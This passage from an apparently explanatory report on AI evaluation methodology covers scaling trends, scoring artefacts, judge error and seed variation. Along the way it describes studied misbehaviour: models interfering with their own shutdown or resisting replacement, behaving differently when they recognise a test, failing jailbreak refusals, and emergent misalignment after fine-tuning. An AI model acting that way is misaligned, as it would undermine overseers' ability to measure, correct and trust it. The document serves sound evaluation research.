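Each c is the effect of one feature's current setting on the log-odds. Each combination of model and environment has its own intercept b, which sets the starting rate. A model that misbehaves often in every version of a scenario therefore has a high b, and this does not affect the estimates of c.

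To compare the two groups of features, the researchers measured how much the strategic ones improved the regression's fit, both on their own and when added to the non-strategic ones. They averaged these two improvements and divided by the improvement from all 12 features to get the strategic share. For example, if strategic features alone improve the fit by 60 units, non-strategic features alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100, then adding the strategic features to the non-strategic ones improves the fit by 100 − 50 = 50 units. The strategic share is the average of 60 and 50, divided by 100, or 55%. In the real data, the share was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough evidence. It showed no clear trend with capability.

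Rephrasing the user's instructions made practically no difference to unsanctioned behaviour, and the eight tag names had very small effects. One tag, "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING", seemed to affect the most capable group of models slightly. The researchers link this to a suspicion that models have learned to recognise the tag from published alignment tests. Instructions that changed the content of the prompt, not just its wording, had some of the largest effects. One example was telling the model not to do anything people would disapprove of.

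This is the best evidence that propensities can be robust to wording, but it comes from long scenarios in which a rephrased sentence is a small part of the text. Many combinations of model and environment also produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they could not reveal an effect of wording. Short questions with two options may be more sensitive to wording.

The amount of irrelevant material in a prompt can mislead a comparison between models, because its effect differs by developer. Adding more increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, made almost no difference in Google's, and had mixed effects in OpenAI's. A chart with small models from Meta and large ones from Anthropic would therefore show a steeper trend with model size in scenarios with a lot of irrelevant material than in those with little.

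The clearest trend was that more capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, although individual models varied widely. The effect was especially large in recent Claude models, and much of it came from one environment, in which a user asks an email assistant to send a message opposing a purchase of AI chips. Failing to send the message counts as unsanctioned. Without a goal conflict, these models almost always sent it. With one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which may be a sensible reaction to a tense situation.

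When the researchers left out this environment and three others where the model's intentions were ambiguous, the effect of goal conflict shrank greatly in the two most capable groups. The 11 environments came from only six scenarios, and just four of those varied goal conflict. The trend therefore has much less support than one might expect from 628,653 samples, for the same reason that many paraphrases of a few stems provide little evidence.

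Recent Claude models also remarked most often, without prompting, that they might be in a test. Their response to a feature could therefore partly reflect how artificial the scenario looked.

### Changes instead of absolute rates

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that changes in behaviour distinguish between explanations better than absolute rates do. Suppose a model resists being shut down in a carefully designed scenario. The model might have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario might be so contrived that equally careful design could have produced almost any behaviour. Removing the threat of shutdown while keeping everything else the same helps to distinguish between these explanations.

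In their second example, one model interferes with its shutdown less often than others do. It may care less about its own survival, or it may just be less willing to tamper with procedures that people have set up. The two explanations predict different behaviour when the threat is not a shutdown procedure. Comparing cases where interference would work with cases where it would not gives more direct evidence about self-preservation.

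Measuring how much a threat changes a model's behavior, rather than how often the model misbehaves, removes much of the effect of wording. If a wording raises a model's log-odds of misbehaving by the same amount with and without the threat, the shift cancels when one is subtracted from the other, even if its size differs between models. It does not cancel if the wording makes the threat more noticeable, especially if it does so more for some models than others. Some decisions still require absolute rates. A company deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know how often it will misbehave, and doubling the odds matters much more when that rate is 20% than when it is 0.01%.

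### Tuning the prompt until the behaviour appears

Circular analysis means using the same data, or the same narrow conditions, both to find an effect and to measure it. The risk is particularly high for rare behaviours. In a hypothetical example from Järviniemi and colleagues, evaluators write a scenario that threatens the model with replacement, and see no misbehaviour. They keep changing the prompt until some appears. Then they remove the threat, see less misbehaviour, and conclude that the model was trying to protect itself.

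Some of that fall would be regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose ten versions of a prompt all have a true rate of 5%, and the evaluators run each 20 times. There is a 54% chance that at least one version will show misbehaviour in three or more runs, a rate of at least 15%. If the evaluators keep that version and run it without the threat, they should expect a rate of about 5% even if the threat makes no difference, so the threat would seem to have tripled the rate.

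On capability tests, the prompt that scores highest often depends on which questions happen to be sampled. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts by accuracy on five random samples of 200 questions, for three models and two benchmarks. The prompt that came first most often did so in only one to three of the five samples.

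Running the chosen prompt again, with and without the threat, removes this sampling error. But the evaluators may still have found phrases that produce the behaviour only in combination with the rest of the prompt. Deleting almost any paragraph might then reduce the behaviour, even one unrelated to self-preservation.

Tuning a prompt on one model can also create a size trend. If evaluators tune the prompt on their largest model, they will keep the phrases that happen to make that model misbehave. Smaller models will tend to misbehave less with the finished prompt, so misbehaviour will appear to grow with model size. Tuning on a small model would favour the opposite trend.

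Järviniemi and colleagues also had to tune their environments, but they tested each revision on random models and random settings of the 12 features, and aimed to raise the average rate across settings. They think this protects their comparisons between features reasonably well, but they do not know how far the results apply to ordinary use.

Some risk of bias remained because certain settings appeared in more runs than others. For example, three quarters of the runs included a goal conflict, so the revisions may have suited those runs best and exaggerated the effect of goal conflict. This bias would produce a trend with capability only if the revisions also worked better on the more capable models. Testing the revisions on randomly chosen models makes that less likely.

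## Can the choice of score create a sudden jump?

After choosing the items, the wording and the order of the options, evaluators have to turn a model's answers into a number. Some scoring methods make a gradual change with model size look sudden.

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and the sharp jump between them could not have been predicted from the small models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the choice of score rather than from the models.

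### All-or-nothing scores

Their main example is arithmetic. Suppose a model with N parameters gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and p rises smoothly with size:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. If the answer has L digits and errors on different digits are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. The average number of wrong digits is L(1 − p). The table shows both scores for five-digit answers.

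| Chance of getting each digit right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

Each step removes exactly one wrong digit, but the share of correct answers stays low and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the contrast. On a test of 200 sums, the model in the first row has a 61% chance of getting none right, which would make it look unable to add.

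*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes a well-known real case involving three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. If the answers had three digits with independent errors, these scores would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit, which is a much steadier rise. The largest model is about 13 times the size of the second, and the scores don't show how accuracy changed between those sizes.

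Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. For longer answers, accuracy jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or change to correct the answer. This score improved smoothly with model size. When they added more problems to the test, even the smallest models scored above chance.

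They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks. An earlier researcher had identified jumps on these tasks, and more than 92% of them appeared under just two scores. One requires the output to match the right answer exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer. Chance may also have produced some of the jumps, because BIG-Bench has nearly 90,000 combinations of task, score and model family.

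Finally, they created jumps on purpose. As small image networks grew, their error in reproducing pictures fell smoothly. When the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent evaluation that counts a run as misbehavior only if the model completes a harmful plan. If the plan has five steps, and the probability of taking each step rises from 50% to 90%, the share of completed plans rises from 3% to 59%. If an evaluation instead counts a model as misbehaving when it does so at least once in ten attempts, the score rises fastest when the rate per attempt is low. Rates of 1%, 5% and 20% per attempt become scores of 10%, 40% and 89%.

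### The likelier answer and the average probability

Evaluators also use an all-or-nothing score when they count the share of items on which the target answer is the more likely one. Suppose each item has two options, and the log-odds of the target answer are normally distributed across items with a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean rises from 0 to 0.4 over five model sizes.

| Mean log-odds | Average probability of the target answer | Items on which the target answer is likelier |
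|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 93% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 98% |

The average probability rises by 10 points and the share of items by 48 points. The share rises much more because most items have log-odds close to zero, where a slight push changes which answer is more likely. If the log-odds had a standard deviation of 2, the same push would raise the average probability to about 56% and the share to 58%, so the two scores would be nearly equal.

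A narrower spread can turn the rapid rise into a jump. If the items' log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their mean rises from −0.4 to 0.4 in four equal steps, the average probability goes from 40% to 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, while the share of items with a probability above 50% goes from 0% to 2%, 50%, 98% and 100%.

The five invented models scored 50%, 58%, 53%, 68% and 66%. If these scores are shares of items, and the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average probability never rises above about 52%. The 15-point jump between the third and fourth models would then be a shift of two percentage points in average probability. Evaluators can check for this by calculating both the share of items and the average probability, as the researcher who re-ran the 2022 sycophancy questions did.

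A bigger rise is not necessarily stronger evidence. If each model in the table answers a separate set of 200 items, the rise from the smallest model to the next is about four standard errors for the share of items and about five for the average probability, which varies less from sample to sample. But if evaluators draw one answer per item instead of reading the probabilities, the rise of 2.5 points is only half a standard error, and they would probably miss it.

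Which score is more useful depends on how people will run the model. If it samples answers at a temperature of 1, users of the largest model in the table will see the target answer 60% of the time, which is its average probability. If it always gives its most likely answer, they will see the target answer on 98% of items. Temperatures between 0 and 1 give results in between, such as about 68% at 0.5, because sampling divides the log-odds by the temperature. The mean log-odds shows whether the underlying tendency changed steadily.

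A jump on a threshold score can matter in practice even if its cause is gradual. People may react to thresholds, for instance by trusting an assistant until they notice its flattery. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement might work this way but say they know of no study that measured it.

Knowing that the cause is gradual helps with forecasting. In the example with the narrow spread, an evaluator who had tested only the two smallest models and counted likelier answers would have seen 0% and 2%, which give little sign of the coming jump. Extrapolating from the same models' mean log-odds, −0.4 and −0.2, would have given a mean of zero for the next model, and so a share of about 50%.

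### Thresholds that survive a smoother score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argued that some thresholds remain even when the score is changed. They trained about 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's test results with its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in its training text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

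On eight of the 12 tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese), performance stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. For the two exams, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy.

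Du and colleagues argue that the improvement in the Brier score before the threshold was not real progress. Suppose each question has four options, and each letter is right equally often. A model that always gives A a probability of 100% gets a Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, where lower is better, even though neither has learned anything about the questions. A family of models that gradually lost its bias toward one letter would therefore improve smoothly on the Brier score without any gain in ability. Du and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in the LaMDA results, where they estimate that only the largest model did better than chance.

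This is a good objection to the Brier score, but it does not establish a sudden jump. The curve bent at the threshold, and performance then climbed gradually. The threshold was also measured in loss, which depends on the amount of training data as well as model size, and losses from different training texts are not directly comparable.

A propensity could show a similar bend even when the score is smooth. For example, a sycophancy score could stay near 50% until models can work out which option matches the user's opinion, and then rise.

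The dispute continued in 2025 and 2026. Berti and colleagues object that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They add that the charts with more test data look smooth partly because of their logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks no bigger than one from 1% to 10%.

They also cite a jump in French–English translation under BLEU, a score that gives partial credit. However, Schaeffer and colleagues had pointed out that BLEU can also change abruptly, because a translation can get zero if it shares no run of four words with the reference translation.

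Newer studies have not settled whether the choice of score creates sudden jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found that models began to memorise them abruptly at a certain size, even when measured by loss, a continuous score. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute jumps to differences between training runs, and these differences also persist on continuous scores.

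By contrast, Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of public models on 12 benchmarks and found only gradual curves. However, their analysis may have missed jumps that occur at a different model size in each family, because averaging across families can smooth them out. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that no performance curve can settle the question, and that researchers need to find a new mechanism inside the model.

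Nearly all this evidence comes from capability tests. For a propensity, a jump that appears only on a threshold score is weak evidence that the model changed suddenly. The evidence is stronger if the jump also appears in the average probability and the mean log-odds, although chance, letter bias or the wording could still have caused the jump.

### Trends near 0% and 100%

Percentages can also make a steady trend look sudden when a behaviour is rare. Suppose each increase in model size adds 1 to the log-odds of a harmful action, starting from −6. The rates for seven models are then 0.2%, 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7%, 12%, 27% and 50%. On a percentage chart, the behaviour seems almost absent in the first few models and then rises sharply, but the same results form a straight line on a log-odds chart.

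The choice of scale can even change which of two trends is steeper. If the rate rises from 1% to 3% in one model family and from 40% to 50% in another, the second family's increase is larger in percentage points (10 against 2), but the first family's is larger in log-odds (1.1 against 0.4). Log-odds are better for asking whether model size has a similar effect in both families. Percentage points are better for estimating harm because they show how many cases are added per thousand conversations, which is 20 in the first family and 100 in the second.

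Log-odds are hard to estimate for rare behaviours. Their standard error is approximately

1/√(np(1 − p)),

where p is the true rate and n the number of independent runs. With 1,000 runs, this is 0.06 at a rate of 50% and about 0.6 at a rate of 0.25%. If no run shows the behaviour, the estimated log-odds are minus infinity. A straight line on a log-odds chart can therefore rest on a handful of cases at its lower end.

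If the items almost never elicit the behaviour, models with different tendencies will all score close to zero. This is called a floor effect, and a ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the scale. In SYCON Bench's five-turn debates, the largest Qwen model already held its position almost to the end on average, so its score had little room to improve. The gap between it and the smallest model therefore had to shrink when a new system prompt helped the smallest model. Longer debates might have preserved more of the gap.

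### Refusals, hedges and unreadable answers

Models do not always give an answer that fits the scoring rule. A small base model may ramble, and a post-trained model may refuse or say it has no preference. If such replies become more or less common as models get larger, the way evaluators count them can create a trend.

Suppose a small and a large model each answer 1,000 items. The small one gives 300 target answers, 300 alternative answers and 400 unreadable ones. The large one gives 450 target answers, 450 alternative answers and 100 unreadable ones.

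| Treatment of unreadable answers | Small model | Large model | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 50% | 50% | None |
| Count them as not showing the behaviour | 30% | 45% | +15 points |
| Count them as showing the behaviour | 70% | 55% | −15 points |

The two lower rows also give the range of possible scores if every unreadable reply contained a real choice. The small model's score could be from 30% to 70% and the large model's from 45% to 55%, so the data are compatible with a rise, a fall or no change.

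How to count refusals depends on what evaluators want to measure. If they are estimating how often users will encounter a harmful reply, a refusal is a harmless outcome and belongs in the total. If they want to know which option a model prefers, a refusal provides little information, so it is safer to leave refusals out and report the range.

Hedged answers raise the same problem. A sycophancy test might label a reply sycophantic unless it clearly corrects the user. "It depends" would then count the same as enthusiastic agreement, and if larger models hedged more, they would appear more sycophantic. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting agreement, correction, hedging, refusal and unreadable replies separately for each model.

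Reading probabilities does not solve the problem either, because rescaling them hides how often the model would give neither permitted answer. A model might give "A" a probability of 1.2% and "B" 0.8%. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these become 60% and 40%, although the model would nearly always have written something else. Reporting the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling would reveal this.

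### Judge errors that change with size

Under the formula from Abbas and colleagues, a judge that is equally accurate on two models shrinks the measured difference between them. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that such a judge multiplies the true difference by the true positive rate (TPR, the share of real cases it catches) minus the false positive rate (FPR, the share of other answers it wrongly flags). They recommend choosing the judge with the largest TPR − FPR. Plain accuracy can favour a worse judge when the behaviour is rare, because a judge can be right most of the time by flagging very little.

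Consistent judge error rates across models matter even more when measuring a trend across model sizes. In the invented example below, the judge catches 80% of real cases at every size, but its false positive rate rises with model size.

| Parameters | False positive rate | Measured rate if the true rate stays at 10% | Measured rate if the true rate falls steadily from 14% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
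| 1 billion | 5% | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| 4 billion | 8% | 15.2% | 17.4% |
| 16 billion | 11% | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| 64 billion | 14% | 20.6% | 21.3% |
| 256 billion | 17% | 23.3% | 23.3% |

The behaviour seems to become much more common with model size, even when its true rate stays constant or falls. False positives distort estimates of rare behaviours the most, because most answers don't show the behaviour and the judge could wrongly flag any of them.

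If evaluators know the judge's error rates, they can correct the score:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula and estimates the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The paper's example judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, so it would measure a true rate of zero as 30% and a true rate of 5% as 33%. When the measured rate is 30%, it takes about 200 calibration examples to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 points, even if the judge labels an unlimited number of other answers.

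Correcting every model with the same error rates can make a false trend larger. If evaluators calibrated the judge only on the smallest model in the table, they would use an FPR of 5% for every model. With the true rate constant at 10%, the corrected scores would rise from 10% to 24%, a larger increase than in the raw scores.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a failure in real data. Two judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judges' raw marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. A correction with shared error rates widened the false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. In all four cases, the 95% interval excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion appeared statistically significant.

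Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but widened the intervals to about 100 points or more. Fiedler got the right direction with another method, PPI++. It starts from the average of the human labels for a model, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's average on the test answers and its average on the labelled ones. The fraction shrinks when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. PPI++ still overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at 13 to 15 points.

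Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, and the difference between models with its interval. A difference close to zero is reassuring but doesn't rule out a misleading gap in the raw marks. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the raw marks put Gemma about 4 points behind. Checking five model sizes with 200 labelled answers each would take 1,000 human labels.

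*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related question, whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. The method first converts the limit to the judge's scale. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a limit of 25% becomes 30%. The measured rate must then fall below the converted limit by a margin that allows for error in the judge's labels and in the estimates of its TPR and FPR.

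The extra judge labels do not always help, because errors in estimating the judge's TPR and FPR carry over into the result, however many answers the judge labels. By their formula, adding this judge's labels to the human labels would make the test more powerful if the true failure rate were 20%, but less powerful if it were 15%. In their simulations, knowing the exact TPR and FPR would have improved the test considerably.

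Calibration also treats the human labels as correct. Feng and colleagues warn that this is doubtful for subjective questions such as safety, where people may disagree about the right label. If people disagree more about larger models' answers, perhaps because those answers contain more hedging, a false trend could remain even when each model is calibrated separately.

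## How many models does a size trend need?

When evaluators estimate a size trend, each model is one observation, whether it answered 200 items or 200,000. If they have almost exact scores for five models, they know how those five behave. But the trend also has to hold for newly trained models of the same sizes, and people usually extend it to larger models that nobody has built yet.

### Two standard errors for one line

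The five invented models scored 50%, 58%, 53%, 68% and 66%, and each has four times as many parameters as the one before. If x numbers the sizes from 0 to 4 and y is the score, the slope of the best-fitting line is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 42/10 = 4.2 points per fourfold increase in size.

There are two ways to work out how uncertain this slope is. The first uses only the error from sampling 200 independent items, which is about 3.4 points per model. Dividing that error by √10, the square root of Σ(x − x̄)², gives a standard error of 1.09 points for the slope. The slope is 3.9 standard errors above zero, which chance alone would produce about once in 10,000 times.

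The second method uses the scatter of the models around the line. The line predicts 50.6%, 54.8%, 59.0%, 63.2% and 67.4%, and the models miss it by −0.6, +3.2, −6.0, +4.8 and −1.4 points. The squared misses add up to 71.6. Dividing by three (the five models minus the two numbers needed to draw a line) and taking the square root gives a typical miss of 4.9 points, and a standard error of 1.55 for the slope. The slope is then only 2.7 standard errors above zero. Because three degrees of freedom give a poor estimate of the typical miss, the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 to 3.18 standard errors, so the trend is not significant. Its 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 9.1 points, compared with 2.1 to 6.3 by the first method.

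The first method tests whether the slope would persist if the same five models answered new items, and the second tests whether it would persist with newly trained models. The scatter includes item error and anything else that shifts one model's score but not its neighbours', such as wording that happens to suit that model or an unlucky training run. In the example, these other causes would have to contribute about 3.5 points per model to explain the scatter. If they do, the slope would have a standard error of about 1.1 even with unlimited items. But item error alone would produce this much scatter about one time in nine, so five models are too few to establish that the extra variation exists.

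The second test assumes that the true relation is a straight line and that the deviations from it are independent, similar in size and roughly bell-shaped in distribution. Two post-trained versions of one base model are not independent. The test also cannot detect a bias that changes steadily with size. If letter bias weakens a little with each step up in size, the scores can still lie close to a line, and the bias becomes part of the measured trend.

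### How easily a few scores line up

When only a few models are tested, a score that rises with each increase in size is weak evidence of a trend, though readers often find it convincing. Four different scores can come in 24 orders, of which one rises throughout and one falls throughout. If size has no effect and every order is equally likely, the scores will rise or fall throughout one time in 12. A report on 100 unrelated behaviours would then show about eight such trends by chance.

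| Models | Chance of a perfect order | Expected among 100 behaviours | Correlation needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 3 | 33 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 1 in 12 | 8 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1 in 60 | 1.7 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 1 in 360 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1 in 1.8 million | almost none | 0.63 |

The last column gives the correlation between score and size at which a single trend becomes significant at the 5% level. The invented models have a correlation of 0.84, just below the required 0.88. Testing many behaviours raises the threshold. With 100 behaviours, a correlation across five models would have to exceed about 0.994 to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%.

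In practice, behaviours are usually related. If one model in the series favours the letter A, or tends to agree with whatever it reads, many of its scores will shift together. With four models, an average of about eight behaviours in 100 will still show a trend by chance, but these trends will cluster, so one report might have none and another thirty. Thirty rising trends in one report can therefore be much weaker evidence than thirty independent ones.

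### Training the same model again

Researchers can directly measure how much models of the same size differ by repeating the training with different seeds. Zhao and colleagues did this with small models, which they trained to count or add and then tested on longer sequences than those seen in training. For each model size, they used 250 seeds for counting and 200 for addition.

At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, models that had learned the general method and models that had not. Someone who trained one model per size could therefore see a sudden jump or an almost straight rise, depending on the seeds. On addition, the most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token. Such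 a jump is real for the individual model and not a product of the chosen score, but it may not occur at the same size in the next series.

An invented example shows how often one run per size could mislead. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 10%, and the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing model sizes. The average score then rises evenly, from 26% to 42%, 58% and 74%. With one run per size, however, there is a 54% chance that the scores will show a single jump from 10% to 90%, at one of the three steps, and a 39% chance that at least one model will score lower than the next smaller one.

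Training large models repeatedly is expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took two Qwen2.5 models, reset their final layers to random values, and continued training them on mixtures of news text and questions from the knowledge test MMLU. They did this 80 times for each mixture in the main experiment. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model again split into two groups. One group scored close to 0% because it did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around or above chance. Resetting a few layers only approximates training from scratch, which might produce more variation.

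Their grammar experiment comes closest to measuring a propensity. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules, and a separate test showed which rule each model had adopted. Most three-layer models followed the correct English rule about 70% of the time. The six-layer models were more consistent, but not all in the same direction. Most of the 80 runs followed the English rule every time, but some never did.

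Complete training runs are available for Pythia, a family of small base models built for research. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) added nine new runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 including the originals. Average accuracy was mostly stable between runs of the same size, except for two of the ten runs at the largest size, where sudden spikes in the loss had disrupted training. A chart with one randomly chosen run per size would have had a one in five chance of using one of these two runs for the largest size.

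Runs with similar average scores can still behave differently in a particular situation. On two of the tests, runs of the same size agreed on individual questions with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ten runs at each of these sizes to find out when abilities appear. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, and others learned at very different points in training. All ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right digit rose abruptly as the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Two models of the same size can therefore differ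 because one had not yet learned this when training ended.

### Repeated runs on propensities

Most of these experiments measured capabilities, but PolyPythias also included three gender-bias tests, on which scores varied widely between runs. The paper attributes this to unreliable tests, with too few or poorly written items, rather than to real differences in bias. That is plausible, but all the runs of one size answered the same items, so a small test alone would not make their scores differ unless the answer options were nearly tied on many items.

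*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) provides better evidence. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. The researchers started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters, three trained on each of 25 mixtures of text. They made two separate safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same safety training both times. They then ran 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on all 150 resulting models, and a judge recorded how often each model failed to refuse.

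With 3,212 independent items, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of at most 0.9 points, but a single model's average typically lay 3.44 points from the average for its training mixture. Averaging three separately trained base models reduced this distance to 1.99 points. Across all 150 models, the training text accounted for 49% of the variation in the overall rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the seed of the safety training for 19%. When Chang and colleagues compared two mixtures using one model from each, the ranking was the reverse of the one given by the full set of models in 23.4% of cases.

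An error of 3.44 points per model is almost the same as the error from measuring a rate near 50% with 200 independent items. Run-to-run variation of this size in the five invented models would alone give the slope a standard error of 1.09. Including the item error would raise it to 1.54, which happens to match the standard error estimated from the scatter.

Chang and colleagues' figure will not apply exactly to other evaluations. Their judge missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 52.8%. A check of its labels lowered that to 27.8%, so the spread in true failure rates could be different. Their largest models are also tiny by current standards. They cite another team that trained ten models with 7 billion parameters. Each run took about 15,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which helps explain why nobody has a comparable figure for the largest models.

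The pretraining run mattered even more for which prompts succeeded. Per-prompt failure rates correlated at 0.98 between two models with the same base, after correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.81 for separate training runs on the same text and 0.78 for runs on different text. Reusing a run's original seed did little to make the results more similar, because small variations in the hardware's calculations are enough to make training diverge from the original run.

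Fine-tuning adds its own randomness. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently depending on whether the prompt mentions survival or death. They fine-tuned two base models with three seeds each. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than MMLU scores did, and some biases were near zero with one seed but much stronger with another. Models with the same base still had more similar biases than models that shared only the fine-tuning data.

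In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) show how a second seed can move an apparent threshold. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, had a judge rate both versions' answers from 0 to 10, and measured the effect as the difference in ratings. They then repeated this with a second seed. The table lists the open models in which the effect was significant at least once.

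| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

From the first seed alone, an evaluator would have concluded that the effect starts between 120 and 235 billion parameters, but with the second seed, the smallest affected model had 30 billion.

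### What else differs between released models

Repeated runs show how much results vary by chance, but they cannot separate the effect of size from other systematic differences between larger and smaller models, because those differences are present in every run. For released models, there are at least four such differences to consider.

The first is the training text, which developers choose and filter differently. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that this can change a refusal rate about as much as chance variation in training does. Plotting scores against pretraining loss instead of size, as Du and colleagues did, does not remove this difference. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss tracks ability across changes of size and architecture as long as the pretraining data stays fixed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025)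 found that switching between web text and computer code for measuring loss could reverse which of two training collections seemed to give better results on a test.

Post-training is the second. In the table above, the two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters, but the effect, averaged over both seeds, was 3.74 points in the post-trained model and 1.82 in the base model. Schreiber and Goldstein also used a different learning rate for each model, following standard rules. The learning rate sets how strongly each batch of examples changes the model. In GPT-4o, cutting it to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment. Some of the relation with size could therefore come from differences in how strongly the fine-tuning affected each model.

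The third is the ability to understand the task, which already complicated the sycophancy results. It can also affect misalignment scores, because a model damaged by fine-tuning may give strange answers without having acquired any bad tendency. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts a change as emergent misalignment only if it reflects a real change in behaviour rather than lost capability. It also uses the same fine-tuning and evaluation procedure for all eight models and 13 datasets, which removes another source of differences.

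Finally, models may recognise that they are being tested. Suppose that models of every size misbehave in 20% of real situations but never when they recognise a test. If a small model recognises 10% of the tests and a large one 60%, their measured rates will be 18% and 8%, and the large model will look much safer.

Studies disagree about whether larger models are better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that the internal signal separating tests from ordinary use grew with model size as a power law across four families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no such general law within families. The signal rose and fell with size in Qwen 2.5 and declined in Gemma 2, and the strongest signs in behaviour came from a model with only 2 billion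 parameters. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) offers a possible reason for the disagreement. Only one of 15 correlations between different measures of test recognition was significant, so studies may be measuring different things under the same name. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that recognition rises with size and correct for it by a standard amount.

### Trends within a family and across families

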